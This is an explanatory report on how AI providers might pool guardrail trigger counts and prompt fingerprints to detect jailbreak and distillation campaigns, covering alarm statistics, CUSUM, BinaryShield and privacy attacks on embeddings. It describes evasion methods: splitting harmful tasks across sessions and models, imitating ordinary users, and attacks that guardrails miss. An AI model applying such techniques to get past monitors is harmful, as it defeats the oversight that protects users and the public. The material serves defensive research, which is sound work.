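Groups of ordinary users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send near-identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar argues that a monitor can catch a campaign only when its accounts look more closely coordinated than any group of ordinary users active that week. One measure of this apparent coordination among ordinary accounts doubled between two periods of the same logs, so a threshold set on last year's data may no longer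 work.

A truly new technique has no baseline because its group didn't exist before. Analysts could compare the group's growth with how earlier groups grew when they were new. Most of those earlier groups would presumably be harmless, such as puzzles and jokes that people copy from one another.

### What pooling adds to a daily alarm

Take one group of triggers at one provider. It normally receives 4 triggers a day, and a campaign adds 2. The provider sounds an alarm on any day with 12 or more. If triggers arrive independently at a steady average rate, the daily count follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *n* triggers is

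P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) ÷ n!

where λ is the average. With λ = 4, the chance of reaching 12 is 0.09%, so false alarms come about once in three years. With the campaign running, λ is 6 and the alarm sounds on 2.0% of days. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.020, or about 50 days.

Now suppose five such providers pool their counts and the campaign hits all of them. The background total is 20, and it rises to 30 during the campaign. An alarm set at 36 keeps the false alarm rate at 0.08% a day and sounds on 15.7% of campaign days. The average wait for an alarm falls to about 6 days.

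Pooling makes the attack easier to detect because it multiplies the signal by 5 but the typical daily fluctuation by only √5, or about 2.2. In a Poisson distribution, that fluctuation is the square root of the average. One provider has a signal of 2 and a fluctuation of √4 = 2, while the pool has a signal of 10 and a fluctuation of √20 ≈ 4.5.

If the campaign touches only one provider, pooling makes it harder to detect, because the other four members add noise but no signal. The pooled average is 22, and the alarm sounds on only 0.4% of days, compared with 2.0% for the affected provider alone.

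A fair comparison should also include a simpler form of cooperation, in which each provider keeps its counts private and tells the others whenever its own alarm goes off. The providers then discover the campaign as soon as any affected provider's alarm goes off.

| Providers hit, out of five | Pooled alarm sounds | Average wait | At least one affected provider's own alarm sounds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
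| 1 | 0.4% of days | 266 days | 2.0% of days | 50 days |
| 2 | 1.3% | 76 days | 4.0% | 25 days |
| 3 | 3.6% | 28 days | 5.9% | 17 days |
| 4 | 8.2% | 12 days | 7.8% | 13 days |
| 5 | 15.7% | 6 days | 9.7% | 10 days |

When a campaign hits all five providers, sharing alarms cuts the time to detect it from 50 days to 10. Pooling counts is faster than sharing alarms only when the campaign hits at least four of the five. But the five separate alarms together produce a false alarm about every 220 days, compared with every 1,240 days for pooled counts. If each provider raised its threshold to 13, there would be a false alarm about every 730 days, and the first true alarm would take about 23 days. At a similar rate of false alarms, pooled counts therefore detect a campaign against all five several times faster.

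Grouping the triggers well may matter even more than adding providers. Suppose the pool finds a narrower group that contains the whole campaign but only a fifth of the background. The five providers together then have 4 background triggers a day and 10 from the campaign. With the alarm threshold back at 12, the alarm sounds on 74% of days, and usually for the first time on day one or two. If the clustering instead splits the campaign evenly across five groups of that size, each group has 4 background triggers and 2 from the campaign a day, the same as a single provider without a pool.

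### Adding up evidence over several days

A daily alarm discards useful information, because it treats a week of slightly high counts as seven ordinary days. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k)

Here *x* is today's count and *k* is a reference value between the normal rate and the rate expected during an attack. The total *S* rises when *x* is above *k* and falls when it is below, but never goes below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. As *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) notes, today's total depends only on yesterday's total and today's count, so the method is easy to run on live data.

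For Poisson counts, the best reference value is

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) ÷ ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀)

where λ₀ is the normal average and λ₁ is the average during an attack. For the pool, this is 10 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 24.7. With *k* rounded to 25 and *h* set at 15 for illustration, a campaign might look like this:

| Day | Pooled count | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 2 |
| 2 | 31 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 7 |
| 4 | 33 | 15 (alarm) |

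None of these days would have set off the daily alarm at 36.

A standard approximation gives the average wait as ln(T) ÷ D. T is the average number of days between false alarms, and D is the evidence that each day of the campaign provides:

D = λ₁ ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

D is 0.43 for one provider and 2.16 for the pool. If false alarms are as rare as before, detection takes roughly 16 days instead of 50 for one provider, and 3 days instead of 6 for the pool. So a provider that switches to CUSUM gets a large part of the benefit without sharing anything. Khilar uses the same kind of formula to argue that an attacker who imitates ordinary users more closely mostly delays detection. Halving D doubles the wait, but the campaign can still be detected as long as some difference remains.

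CUSUM doesn't help the pool detect a campaign that hits only one member. The pooled average is then 22, below the reference value of 24.7, so the running total keeps falling back to zero.

Statisticians have long studied this problem, because hospitals and public health agencies also monitor many streams of data without knowing which ones will change. *Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring* (2022) describes one solution, Mei's, which computes a CUSUM for each stream and adds the results. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) notes that this rule is relatively slow to detect a change in only a few streams. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) offers a test that starts from an assumed fraction of affected streams and weighs each stream's evidence accordingly. These methods all need separate counts for each provider, so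 they wouldn't work with a pool that publishes only a grand total.

### From an alarm to an analyst

A pool would follow many groups at once. With 1,000 groups and a daily false alarm rate of 0.08% each, it would get at least one false alarm on most days. With 10,000 groups, it would get about eight a day. A small team could investigate eight a day, but only if each alarm came with enough information to judge it, such as sample prompts, the providers affected, and any recent change to their guardrails.

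The analyst also has to decide whether there is an attack at all. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) warns that unusual totals do not by themselves establish coordination, intent or responsibility. In Khilar's results, innocent activity set off one of the detectors as often as distillation did. When a handful of accounts ran a standard set of mathematics questions to test a model, they triggered it in 79 to 80% of weeks. The detector responded to accounts that shifted topic together, which companies testing a model also do.

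When the same detector fired on a campaign, 94 to 100% of the accounts it listed belonged to the attacker, but the list included only 12 to 31% of the attacker's accounts. Analysts would have good leads and would still have to find most of the attacker's accounts by other means, such as payment details or internet addresses.

### Attacks without triggers, and triggers without attacks

The most serious gap is that a successful jailbreak may not produce a trigger to count. Wang and colleagues define a successful attack as one in which the guardrail allows the exchange and the model still produces harmful content. In the five-provider example, the campaign's 10 daily triggers might come from 11 requests, with guardrails catching 90%. If the attackers improve their technique and guardrails catch only 10%, the same 11 requests add about 1 trigger a day. The pooled count falls to 21, and the attack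 appears to have ended even though most of its requests now get past the guardrails.

Some attack techniques may never produce many triggers. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on twelve families of known jailbreaks, using real users' prompts to set thresholds that flagged about 5% of harmless prompts. On one model, one detector caught 95.6% of attacks from one family but only 0.2% from another. If attackers used both families equally, the first would produce nearly 500 times as many triggers. When the researchers lowered the false-positive limit to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families.

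These blind spots differ between guardrails, which is an argument for pooling. On another model, one detector caught 11.4% of a family of attacks and a second caught 81.2%. A provider using the first would learn about attacks it had missed from a provider using the second. The benefit would be smaller if both providers bought their guardrails from the same vendor, since they would tend to miss the same attacks.

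CUSUM can't make up for weak signals either. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a test of a CUSUM monitor that added up a harmfulness score over the turns of a conversation. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged just over one in ten of those, but more than one in seven of the harmless conversations. CUSUM relies on scores rising once an attack begins, and in these attacks they hardly rose.

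Trigger counts can also rise without an attack. If a vendor's update makes every member's guardrail 50% more sensitive, the pooled background rises from 20 to 30, the same increase that the campaign caused. Members could recognise this cause if each trigger record included the guardrail version. A viral prompt is harder to rule out, because unconnected people start sending similar text to every provider at once, as they also do when a new jailbreak spreads.

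Such shared influences also undermine the pooled figures, which assume that the five backgrounds vary independently. If the backgrounds instead rise and fall together, the pool's background might be 24 on half of all days and 16 on the rest. The average would still be 20, but false alarms would rise from 0.08% to about 0.66% of days. The pool would have to raise its threshold and would lose part of its advantage. Nobody has published figures showing how closely the trigger counts of different AI providers move together.

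### When providers count different things

Adding up trigger counts makes sense only if a trigger means the same thing in every guardrail. *Lost in Localization* (2025), a study of guardrails in several languages, has a table that maps the harm categories of 11 guardrails to a common scheme. Microsoft's Azure service has one category for self-harm, OpenAI's moderation tool has three, and the services from Amazon and Google have none by that name. Amazon has separate categories for hate and insults. Its "misconduct" category and Google's "dangerous content" both correspond to a single category in the common scheme.

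Categories with similar names can have different definitions. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares the definitions in 17 such schemes. Llama Guard, Meta's open guardrail, defines its suicide and self-harm category by whether a response encourages or enables the act. OpenAI has a separate category for people who say they intend to hurt themselves. A message from a user in crisis would clearly belong in OpenAI's category, but it would fit Llama Guard's definition only if the model's response encouraged or enabled self-harm.

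Agreeing on definitions might not be enough. Advertisers pay "brand safety" companies to rate whether news pages are suitable for their ads, a task much like a guardrail's. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) found that three such companies disagreed on 41.57% of the articles all three had rated. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.35, while researchers normally want at least 0.8. Differences in strictness did not explain all of the disagreement, because the strictest company rated 21 articles safe that the most lenient one rated unsafe.

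A pool could avoid some of this by comparing each provider only with its own past counts. If two companies' self-harm counts both double, that is informative even if they count different things. The pool could also group triggers by prompt content and ignore the providers' labels.

### Harm split across sessions

In all these examples, at least some of the attacker's requests trigger a guardrail. An attacker can avoid that by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and asking for each in a new conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tests how well this works and how a defender might detect it. Both researchers had earlier worked on BinaryShield, the proposal for matching prompts across services.

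They chose two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, and had experts divide each into smaller tasks. They then gave the tasks to nine models in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a separate session. They ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. A language model graded the combined results against a checklist, and an attack counted as successful if it completed at least half the items.

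Success rose from 18.7% with a single prompt to 26% over one conversation and 37.4% over separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the tasks were spread out. Splitting the work made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first write down the components that each type of attack requires. A language model then reads what the assistant produced in a session and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The system combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts once the user has obtained it in any session:

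inventory = session 1 OR session 2 OR session 3 …

Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a preset share of any attack's components. Harmless sessions and repeated requests add nothing new to the inventory, so an attacker can't dilute it with ordinary conversations. An analyst can also see which components led to the flag.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and judged them together.

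| Detector | Attacks caught (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) | F1, which combines the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

The simpler cross-session detector did almost as well as Magnet, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. Magnet's advantage was clearer when the researchers copied one of an attacker's sessions 25 times to crowd out the others. Magnet still caught 66% of attacks, while the simpler detector caught 43%.

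Magnet's high precision depends on the test set, which Isak and Dressman balanced between attacks and other traffic. If half the scenarios were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, would get 75 correct flags and about 36,000 wrong ones. Magnet's flags, like a guardrail's, would need further checks before anyone acted on them.

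The test is good evidence for joining weak signals but weaker evidence for pooling triggers. Magnet analyses all of a user's sessions, and much of the evidence is in those where no guardrail fired. It links sessions by a single user ID and assumes that attackers don't spread the work over several accounts. It can recognise only attacks that experts have described in advance. Isak and Dressman expect that an attacker who sent each task to whichever model was weakest at recognising it would do better still. In principle, providers could combine their inventories with the same OR, but only if they could tell that two accounts belonged to one person.

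In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to link sessions without user IDs when one attacker targets several of a company's AI agents at different times. Their software compares the order in which an agent used its tools and small habits of spelling and phrasing in the prompts. HDBSCAN then clusters the sessions and leaves isolated ones unassigned. Given one pair of sessions from the same campaign and one from different campaigns, the software scored the same-campaign pair higher 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and for the best method based only on each session's guardrail score, the figure was 52%.

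Tool use alone gave 78% and phrasing alone 71%, so a pool that shared only harm categories and scores would lose most of the information that links attacks. The result also depends partly on the data, which the researchers generated with language models that imitated different attackers, each with its own style. When they gave each attacker two styles and let attackers share them, the figure fell from 82% to 60%. They recommend using the scores to rank cases for analysts, not to block anyone automatically.

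Giving a language model the full history is no easy substitute for pooled counts. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) wrote test scenarios in which an attack unfolds over many sessions. One version disguised the individual messages so that the attack was visible only across sessions. A model that received every message in order caught about half as many attacks in this version as in the easier one, although the messages fit well within its input limit. Keeping only the 50 most suspicious fragments worked better. The benchmark has only 54 scenarios per version and used a single family of models as the judge.

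### Evidence from real providers

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on trigger records from more than one AI provider. Khilar came closest to real conditions, testing on 17 weeks of conversations that were not used to design the detectors. The best detector caught simple distillation campaigns in every week, with a false alarm rate of about 2%, and still caught 50 to 96% of campaigns padded with ordinary prompts. But the logs came from one service, and Khilar had inserted the campaigns. The attacker's 50 accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. No detector was both sensitive and reliable when that share was 2.5% or less, and an attacker's share on a large service would be far smaller still. Azarafrooz released the scenarios partly to encourage others to build larger datasets covering several providers.

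The figures of 4 background triggers and 2 from a campaign are therefore invented, and real figures could make pooling look much better or much worse. Providers could find out which without exchanging any prompts. Each would count its past triggers by day in an agreed set of groups and mark the dates of campaigns it later confirmed. By comparing these records, they could see how often campaigns hit several providers in the same weeks, whether background counts rise and fall together, and how many days earlier a pooled alarm would have gone off.

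## Matching attacks without exchanging the prompts

Daily counts can show that a group of triggers is growing, but not that a prompt one provider blocked on Monday is a rewording of one that another provider let through on Tuesday. To find that out, the providers have to compare the prompts or something computed from them, such as fingerprints. BinaryShield is the most detailed proposal for comparing fingerprints instead of text. Gill and colleagues designed it for services within one company that aren't allowed to read each other's logs. They see it as a step towards industry-wide threat feeds, whose members would have more reason to distrust one another.

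### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

When a guardrail flags a prompt, software first replaces personal details with placeholders. A request to move money out of John Smith's account becomes "move [AMOUNT] out of [PERSON]'s account". The software also removes the names of organisations and places. It can miss details, and a prompt can identify someone without naming them, for instance by describing a rare illness and an unusual job.

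The software then computes an embedding of the remaining text, which had 768 numbers in the main tests. BinaryShield keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 for a positive number and 0 for anything else. With invented embeddings of four numbers, the result might look like this:

| Text | Embedding | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompt | 0.12, −0.40, 0.03, −0.07 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Reworded prompt | 0.10, −0.35, −0.01, −0.09 | 1 0 0 0 |

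The rewording barely changed any of the numbers, but one was close enough to zero to switch sign. With 768 numbers, such switches matter less, and prompts with similar meanings still share most of their signs.

Next, BinaryShield flips some of the bits at random, a technique called randomised response. It keeps each bit with probability

p = e^α ÷ (e^α + 1)

where α is a setting the service chooses. At α = 0, *p* is one half and the fingerprint is pure noise. At α = 2, which the researchers used in most of their tests, *p* is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.881. Each bit then has an 11.9% chance of flipping, so about 92 of the 768 flip.

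The service sends this fingerprint to the others, along with facts about its system that it does not consider private, such as the region and the tools the model used. The other services have fingerprinted their own past prompts in the same way. They compare fingerprints by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two fingerprints differ, and count a match when the distance is at or below a threshold. They report only the number of matches.

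The flips don't ruin the comparison, because their total effect is predictable. If both services add noise at α = 2, the average distance is

distance = 161 + 0.58 × (signs that differed before the noise)

Two fingerprints of the same prompt therefore differ in about 161 places, while fingerprints of unrelated prompts differ in about 384, because about half their signs match by chance. In one test the best threshold was 276 differences, which corresponds to about 198 differing signs before the noise was added. A receiving service could separate the two groups more clearly by adding no noise to its own records, which don't need it because they never leave the service.

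All members need the same embedding model, because fingerprints from different models are not comparable. If the pool changes models, members have to recompute their old fingerprints from the original prompts, which they may have deleted. The choice of model also affects privacy. Some of the tests used a model that OpenAI offers through its API, so a rival company using it would have to send its flagged prompts to OpenAI, even though the fingerprints are meant to avoid sharing prompts.

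### How accurate the matching was

No public dataset shows the same attack arriving at several services, so Gill and colleagues made their own. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write variants of jailbreak prompts that people had used, either by replacing up to 20 words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole prompt. The test contained equal numbers of attack pairs (an original and its variant) and harmless pairs (two unrelated harmless prompts). For comparison, they ran SimHash, an older method that gives similar codes to texts with similar wording.

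BinaryShield and SimHash were both close to perfect when GPT-4o replaced ten words or fewer. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield reached an F1 of 0.94 (precision 0.92, recall 0.95). SimHash reached only 0.77, because it depends on the wording, which a paraphrase changes while keeping the meaning.

The researchers then mixed the attack variants into a set of real ChatGPT conversations and checked whether a search with the original prompt ranked its variant first. Among 100,000 entries, BinaryShield ranked the correct entry first 79.2% of the time and in the top five 92.9% of the time. Ordinary embeddings with no privacy protection scored 85.3% and 96.5%. On a second collection of jailbreaks, BinaryShield ranked the correct entry first 93.8% of the time, compared with 99.3% for ordinary embeddings.

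BinaryShield was also about 38 times faster, searching the 100,000 entries for 968 attacks in 0.38 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds for ordinary embeddings. Almost all of that gain comes from keeping only the sign of each number in the embedding, because computers can compare bits very quickly, so a company could get the same speed without adding noise.

These results come from English prompts, and one model wrote all the variants. Human attackers might translate a prompt, shorten it, or keep one trick and change everything around it. Microsoft's own jailbreak detector flagged 78.0% of the paraphrases and 80.4% of the originals, so the paraphrases still resembled attacks, but this doesn't show that they would have worked on a model. The researchers also chose their thresholds on the test data and warn that these may not suit other attacks.

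Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points as the collection grew from 10,000 to 100,000 entries. The researchers describe a company whose ten services handle 100 million queries a day and keep 30 days of fingerprints. Each service would hold about 300 million entries, 3,000 times as many as in the largest test. If accuracy kept falling by 1.9 points for each tenfold increase, it would be around 73% at that size, but nobody has tested a collection nearly that large.

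### How many matches would be genuine

BinaryShield's precision of 0.92, like Magnet's, comes from a balanced test. A service searching its logs would compare a fingerprint with thousands of unrelated prompts for each related one. The published figures imply the following false match rate:

false match rate = 0.95 × (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 8.3%

Now suppose a service makes 10,000 comparisons, and one of them is with a genuine variant of the attack.

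expected true matches = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

expected false matches = 9,999 × 0.083 ≈ 826

genuine share = 0.95 ÷ 827 ≈ 0.1%

An analyst would read about 870 matched prompts for each genuine one. For half the matches to be genuine, the false match rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. The paraphrase test could not have measured a rate that low, since its error counts suggest it had only about 950 harmless pairs.

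A stricter threshold would reduce false matches. In the test with ten replaced words, BinaryShield made only 4 false matches. If that test also had about 950 harmless pairs, the false-match rate was about 0.4%, and roughly 2% of matches would be genuine. But the service would miss more of the heavily reworded attacks, where BinaryShield has its advantage over SimHash.

The real false match rate could also be higher than 8.3%. Two random harmless prompts usually have little in common, so they are easy to tell apart. The test included no pairs chosen to be difficult, such as a novelist's question about a poison and a poisoner's question, which are much more alike. Gill and colleagues expect the accompanying system facts, such as whether both prompts led the model to open an e-mail tool, to remove some false matches, but they had no data to check this.

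Their ranking test avoids the threshold, but every search in it had a correct answer somewhere in the collection. In real use, most fingerprints would have no counterpart at a given service, and the ranking would still return a top result.

### What the random flips guarantee

S. L. Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for survey questions that people might not answer honestly. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have cheated on their taxes, and 200 of them have. Each person gives the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. About 350 people say yes, 150 who cheated and 200 who didn't. The researcher knows the 75% probability, so they can work back to the true figure of 20% without being sure about any individual.

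The survey protects people because each person gives one noisy answer and the researcher needs only the total. BinaryShield takes 768 noisy answers from a single prompt and uses them to recognise that prompt.

Differential privacy makes the difference measurable. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, give the definition for data that people scramble before sharing it. For any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any set of outputs,

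Pr[output from x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from x′]

A small epsilon (ε) means an observer learns little about which input produced the output. At ε = 1, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely from one input as from another. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000.

For one bit of a BinaryShield fingerprint, epsilon is α. At α = 2, a bit is at most 7.4 times as likely to have come from one value as from the other, which leaves some doubt about that bit. But two prompts may differ in every sign, and the ratios multiply across the bits:

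worst-case ε = 768 × 2 = 1,536

The corresponding limit on the ratio is e^1,536, or about 10^667. This bound is mathematically valid but too large to rule out anything of practical importance.

| α per bit | Bits flipped, out of 768 | F1 on paraphrases | Worst-case ε for the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 0.65 | 192 |
| 1 | 207 | 0.80 | 768 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 0.90 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.94 | 1,536 |
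| 3 | 36 | 0.95 | 2,304 |

None of these settings comes close to a meaningful privacy guarantee. An epsilon of 1 for the whole fingerprint would require α = 0.0013, at which BinaryShield would keep each bit with a probability of 50.03%. Matching fails well before α gets that low. In a search of 50,000 entries, top-ranked accuracy fell from 72.6% at α = 1.5 to 44.1% at α = 1 and 0% at α = 0.1. The fingerprints in that test were longer, about 3,072 bits judging by their storage size, so the worst-case epsilon was still about 307 at α = 0.1. At that setting, noisy fingerprints of the same prompt would be only about 4 bits closer together than those of unrelated prompts, while the distance typically varies by about 28 bits by chance.

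Few prompts differ in every sign, so most pairs are better protected than in the worst case. Tsai and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, metric differential privacy, which gives less protection the more two inputs differ. BinaryShield satisfies a version of it, with an epsilon of 2 for each sign in which two prompts differ. Prompts that differ in one sign are hard to tell apart. But a difference of ten signs is enough to raise epsilon to 20, which allows one prompt to be up to 485 million times as likely as the other to produce a given output.

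Anyone who holds a fingerprint and the embedding model can check a guess. The signs of the correct prompt will differ from the fingerprint in about 92 places, give or take 9, and those of an unrelated prompt in about 384, give or take 14, so an unrelated guess would almost never pass. A former employer who suspected that someone had asked a chatbot about suing the company could try a few dozen likely wordings. Matching services do much the same when they search their logs, so no choice of α can allow matching and prevent this kind of guessing.

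Repeated prompts weaken the protection further. If a user sends a wrongly flagged prompt five times and the service adds fresh noise each time, an observer can recover all but about 11 of the 768 bits by taking the majority value of each. Reusing the first noisy version would solve this for exact repeats, but not for slight rewordings.

Gill and colleagues argue that some privacy remains even at high α, because the distance between the original and the noisy code never reaches zero. That distance offers little protection in the guessing example, where 92 wrong bits do not hide a prompt because the other 676 are right. The researchers leave the choice of α to each organisation's privacy team. They consider an attacker who sends malicious prompts and never sees a fingerprint. They did not test whether a recipient could reconstruct the text, though recipients would be the main concern among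 rival companies.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who has no guess to confirm can still try to recover the text from its embedding alone, which is called embedding inversion. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, the best-known attack of this kind. One model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess and compares it with the target, and a second model uses the difference to correct the guess. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 94%. Their attack did much worse on texts longer or shorter than those it had trained on.

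Text can also be recovered from newer commercial embeddings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a smaller model from the same family as the one in BinaryShield's search tests. They recovered 47.4% of health instructions and 24.5% of general ones, all 60 to 80 characters long, not counting differences in capitalization or surrounding spaces. The health instructions may have been easier to recover because so many of them begin the same way.

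*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares attacks that each require either access to the embedding model or leaked examples of texts with their embeddings. Pool members would already have the model, since they need it to make their own fingerprints. Keeping its name secret from outsiders might not work for long, because Raelijohn and colleagues could identify the model behind a search system from a list of candidates, using only the documents the system returned. The attack in *Zero2Text* (2026) doesn't require the attacker to train a special model first.

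Adding noise to embeddings looked like a good defence at first. A small amount of random noise stopped Vec2Text and hardly affected searches. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, then built an attack for noisy embeddings, with a first stage that removes much of the noise. They scored it by word overlap with the original text, where 1 is perfect:

| Attack | Word overlap (F1) |
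|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean embeddings | 0.87 |
| Vec2Text on noisy embeddings | 0.50 |
| Vec2Text, retrained on noisy embeddings | 0.58 |
| New attack on noisy embeddings | 0.77 |

The new attack scored 0.89 on noisy embeddings of toxic prompts, almost the same as Vec2Text on clean ones. These prompts were the closest in the test to what a guardrail would flag. Doubling the noise in the main test lowered the new attack's score only to 0.72. The attacker had to know or estimate how much noise the defender added, but a pool would have to tell its members the value of α anyway.

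Some attacks on noisy embeddings fail. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that inversion recovered no meaningful wording from embeddings averaged over blocks of four tokens and then scrambled. That attack lacked a noise-removal stage like the one that made Wang and colleagues' attack succeed.

None of these experiments attacked sign-only codes with random flips, so it remains unknown how much of a prompt a BinaryShield fingerprint reveals. In the closest test on text, Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in an embedding to one of 256 levels. Text recovery fell sharply, while search quality hardly changed. On a set of scientific claims, the score for matching word sequences dropped from 56.6 to 24.2 out of 100. On short questions from Quora, which look more like chatbot prompts, it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

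Rounding embeddings to 256 levels removes very little information, and it probably worked so well because the attackers used a model trained on unrounded embeddings. Noise also looked effective until someone trained an attack to deal with it. The success of 256-level rounding is therefore weak evidence that BinaryShield, which leaves only two levels, gives much stronger protection.

Other research suggests that signs preserve much of the original embedding. RaBitQ, a method for compressing embeddings, rotates them at random and then keeps only the signs (*RaBitQ-SSD*, 2026). According to *SAQ* (2025), the compressed version has a similarity of about 0.8 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 11.9% of the signs would reduce that to about 0.61. BinaryShield doesn't rotate its embeddings, so its figure may differ. The noisy embeddings that Wang and colleagues attacked in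 their main tests had similarities of 0.92 and 0.97, so a BinaryShield fingerprint is a considerably harder target.

Fingerprints that are harder to reverse are not necessarily safe. After the flips, each bit can still carry up to 0.47 bits of information, and the whole fingerprint up to 363. That would be enough to single out one text among 10^109, although real fingerprints hold less because their signs are not independent. Much shorter codes can preserve words. *Unsupervised Neural Generative Semantic Hashing* (2019) tested how well a model could reconstruct the words of news posts from codes of 16 and 128 bits. The words that were hardest to reconstruct tended to be common, uninformative ones. That model was trained to store words in its codes, whereas BinaryShield's was not. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes how rough versions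 of pictures were rebuilt from the short codes that online platforms use to recognise abusive images.

Someone with one fingerprint seems quite likely to be able to recover the subject of a long prompt, but unlikely to recover its exact wording. Even a poor reconstruction might reveal that someone asked about HIV treatment. Until someone trains an attack on these fingerprints, a pool's operators should handle them as confidential text with the names removed.

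### What other methods reveal and detect

Exact hashing is the simplest alternative. Each provider hashes its flagged prompts and shares the hashes. Here too, members can test guesses about each other's prompts, by hashing likely ones and looking for matches. A secret key shared among the members would stop outsiders from doing this, but not members. Hashing whole prompts finds only exact copies. Hashing every run of, say, twelve words would also catch a jailbreak that people copy from a forum and paste in front of different requests. Exact hashing works best for indicators that attackers can't reword, such as web domains and email addresses.

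Private set intersection lets two providers find the items they have in common without seeing each other's remaining items. In one version, provider A converts each item to a number *x*, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the result to provider B. B raises it to its own secret power *b* and sends it back. B's items go through the same two steps in the opposite order. Because

(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a

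an item that both providers hold ends up as the same number, and they can compare the results. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from x^a to x without knowing *a*. A provider could still add guesses to its own list, but each guess takes up a place in an exchange that the other side can limit or refuse. With ordinary hashes, it could test billions of guesses alone.

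The basic method also finds only exact matches. Cryptographers have designed versions that match items within a chosen Hamming distance, but these need much more computation. A pool could in principle run one on sign-only codes with no random flips. Members would learn only about close matches, which would protect customers far better than sending every fingerprint to every member. This approach would not reduce the number of false matches much.

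Secure aggregation gives a pool the total of its members' counts and hides the individual counts. Suppose three providers have 6, 3 and 7 triggers in a group today. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. With 50 for A and B, 35 for A and C, and 20 for B and C, they send:

A: 6 + 50 + 35 = 91

B: 3 − 50 + 20 = −27

C: 7 − 35 − 20 = −48

The random numbers cancel, leaving a total of 16. The pool can watch this total for a sudden rise, but it can't tell which provider the attack has hit. In a pool of two, each provider could find the other's count by subtracting its own from the total.

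A total can still expose someone if an observer knows almost everything else that went into it. Adding noise to the total solves this and barely affects detection. If each user can add at most one trigger a day to a group, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε gives the published count an epsilon of ε. At ε = 1, that standard deviation is about 1.4 triggers. In the earlier example of five providers with 20 background triggers a day, the count already had a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the noise would raise it only to 4.7. The campaign's 10 extra triggers would stand out almost as clearly as before, with an epsilon of 1 instead of BinaryShield's 1,536.

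That guarantee covers one group on one day. Someone who triggers the same guardrail every day for a month would have a combined epsilon of 30. The limit of one trigger per user also hides campaigns run from a few busy accounts. Raising the limit to ten would require ten times as much noise, about 14 triggers, which is more than the campaign adds.

Counting works only for groups that the members have agreed on in advance. Differentially private methods for finding common items can discover new groups, but they publish a phrase only after enough users have sent it. With a minimum of 20 users, for example, they would reveal a jailbreak spreading on social media but miss one that three people were still perfecting. They also treat each wording as a separate item unless members group the prompts first.

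The last option is to give the text to an analyst every member trusts. An analyst can recognise a technique nobody has described before, dismiss an obvious false positive, and notice an odd combination of facts. Anthropic investigated the planned chikungunya experiments because the request named a military institute, a name that BinaryShield's first step would have deleted. But one break-in or court order at the analyst's office could expose flagged conversations from every member.

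| Method | What it reveals | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes | Identical prompts, and any prompt a member guesses | Copied text, domains, addresses | Any rewording defeats it |
| Private set intersection | Shared items and usually the length of each list | The same as exact hashes | Close matching costs much more |
| BinaryShield | Probably the subject of every shared prompt, and any prompt a member guesses | Paraphrased attacks | Nearly all matches are false when real ones are rare |
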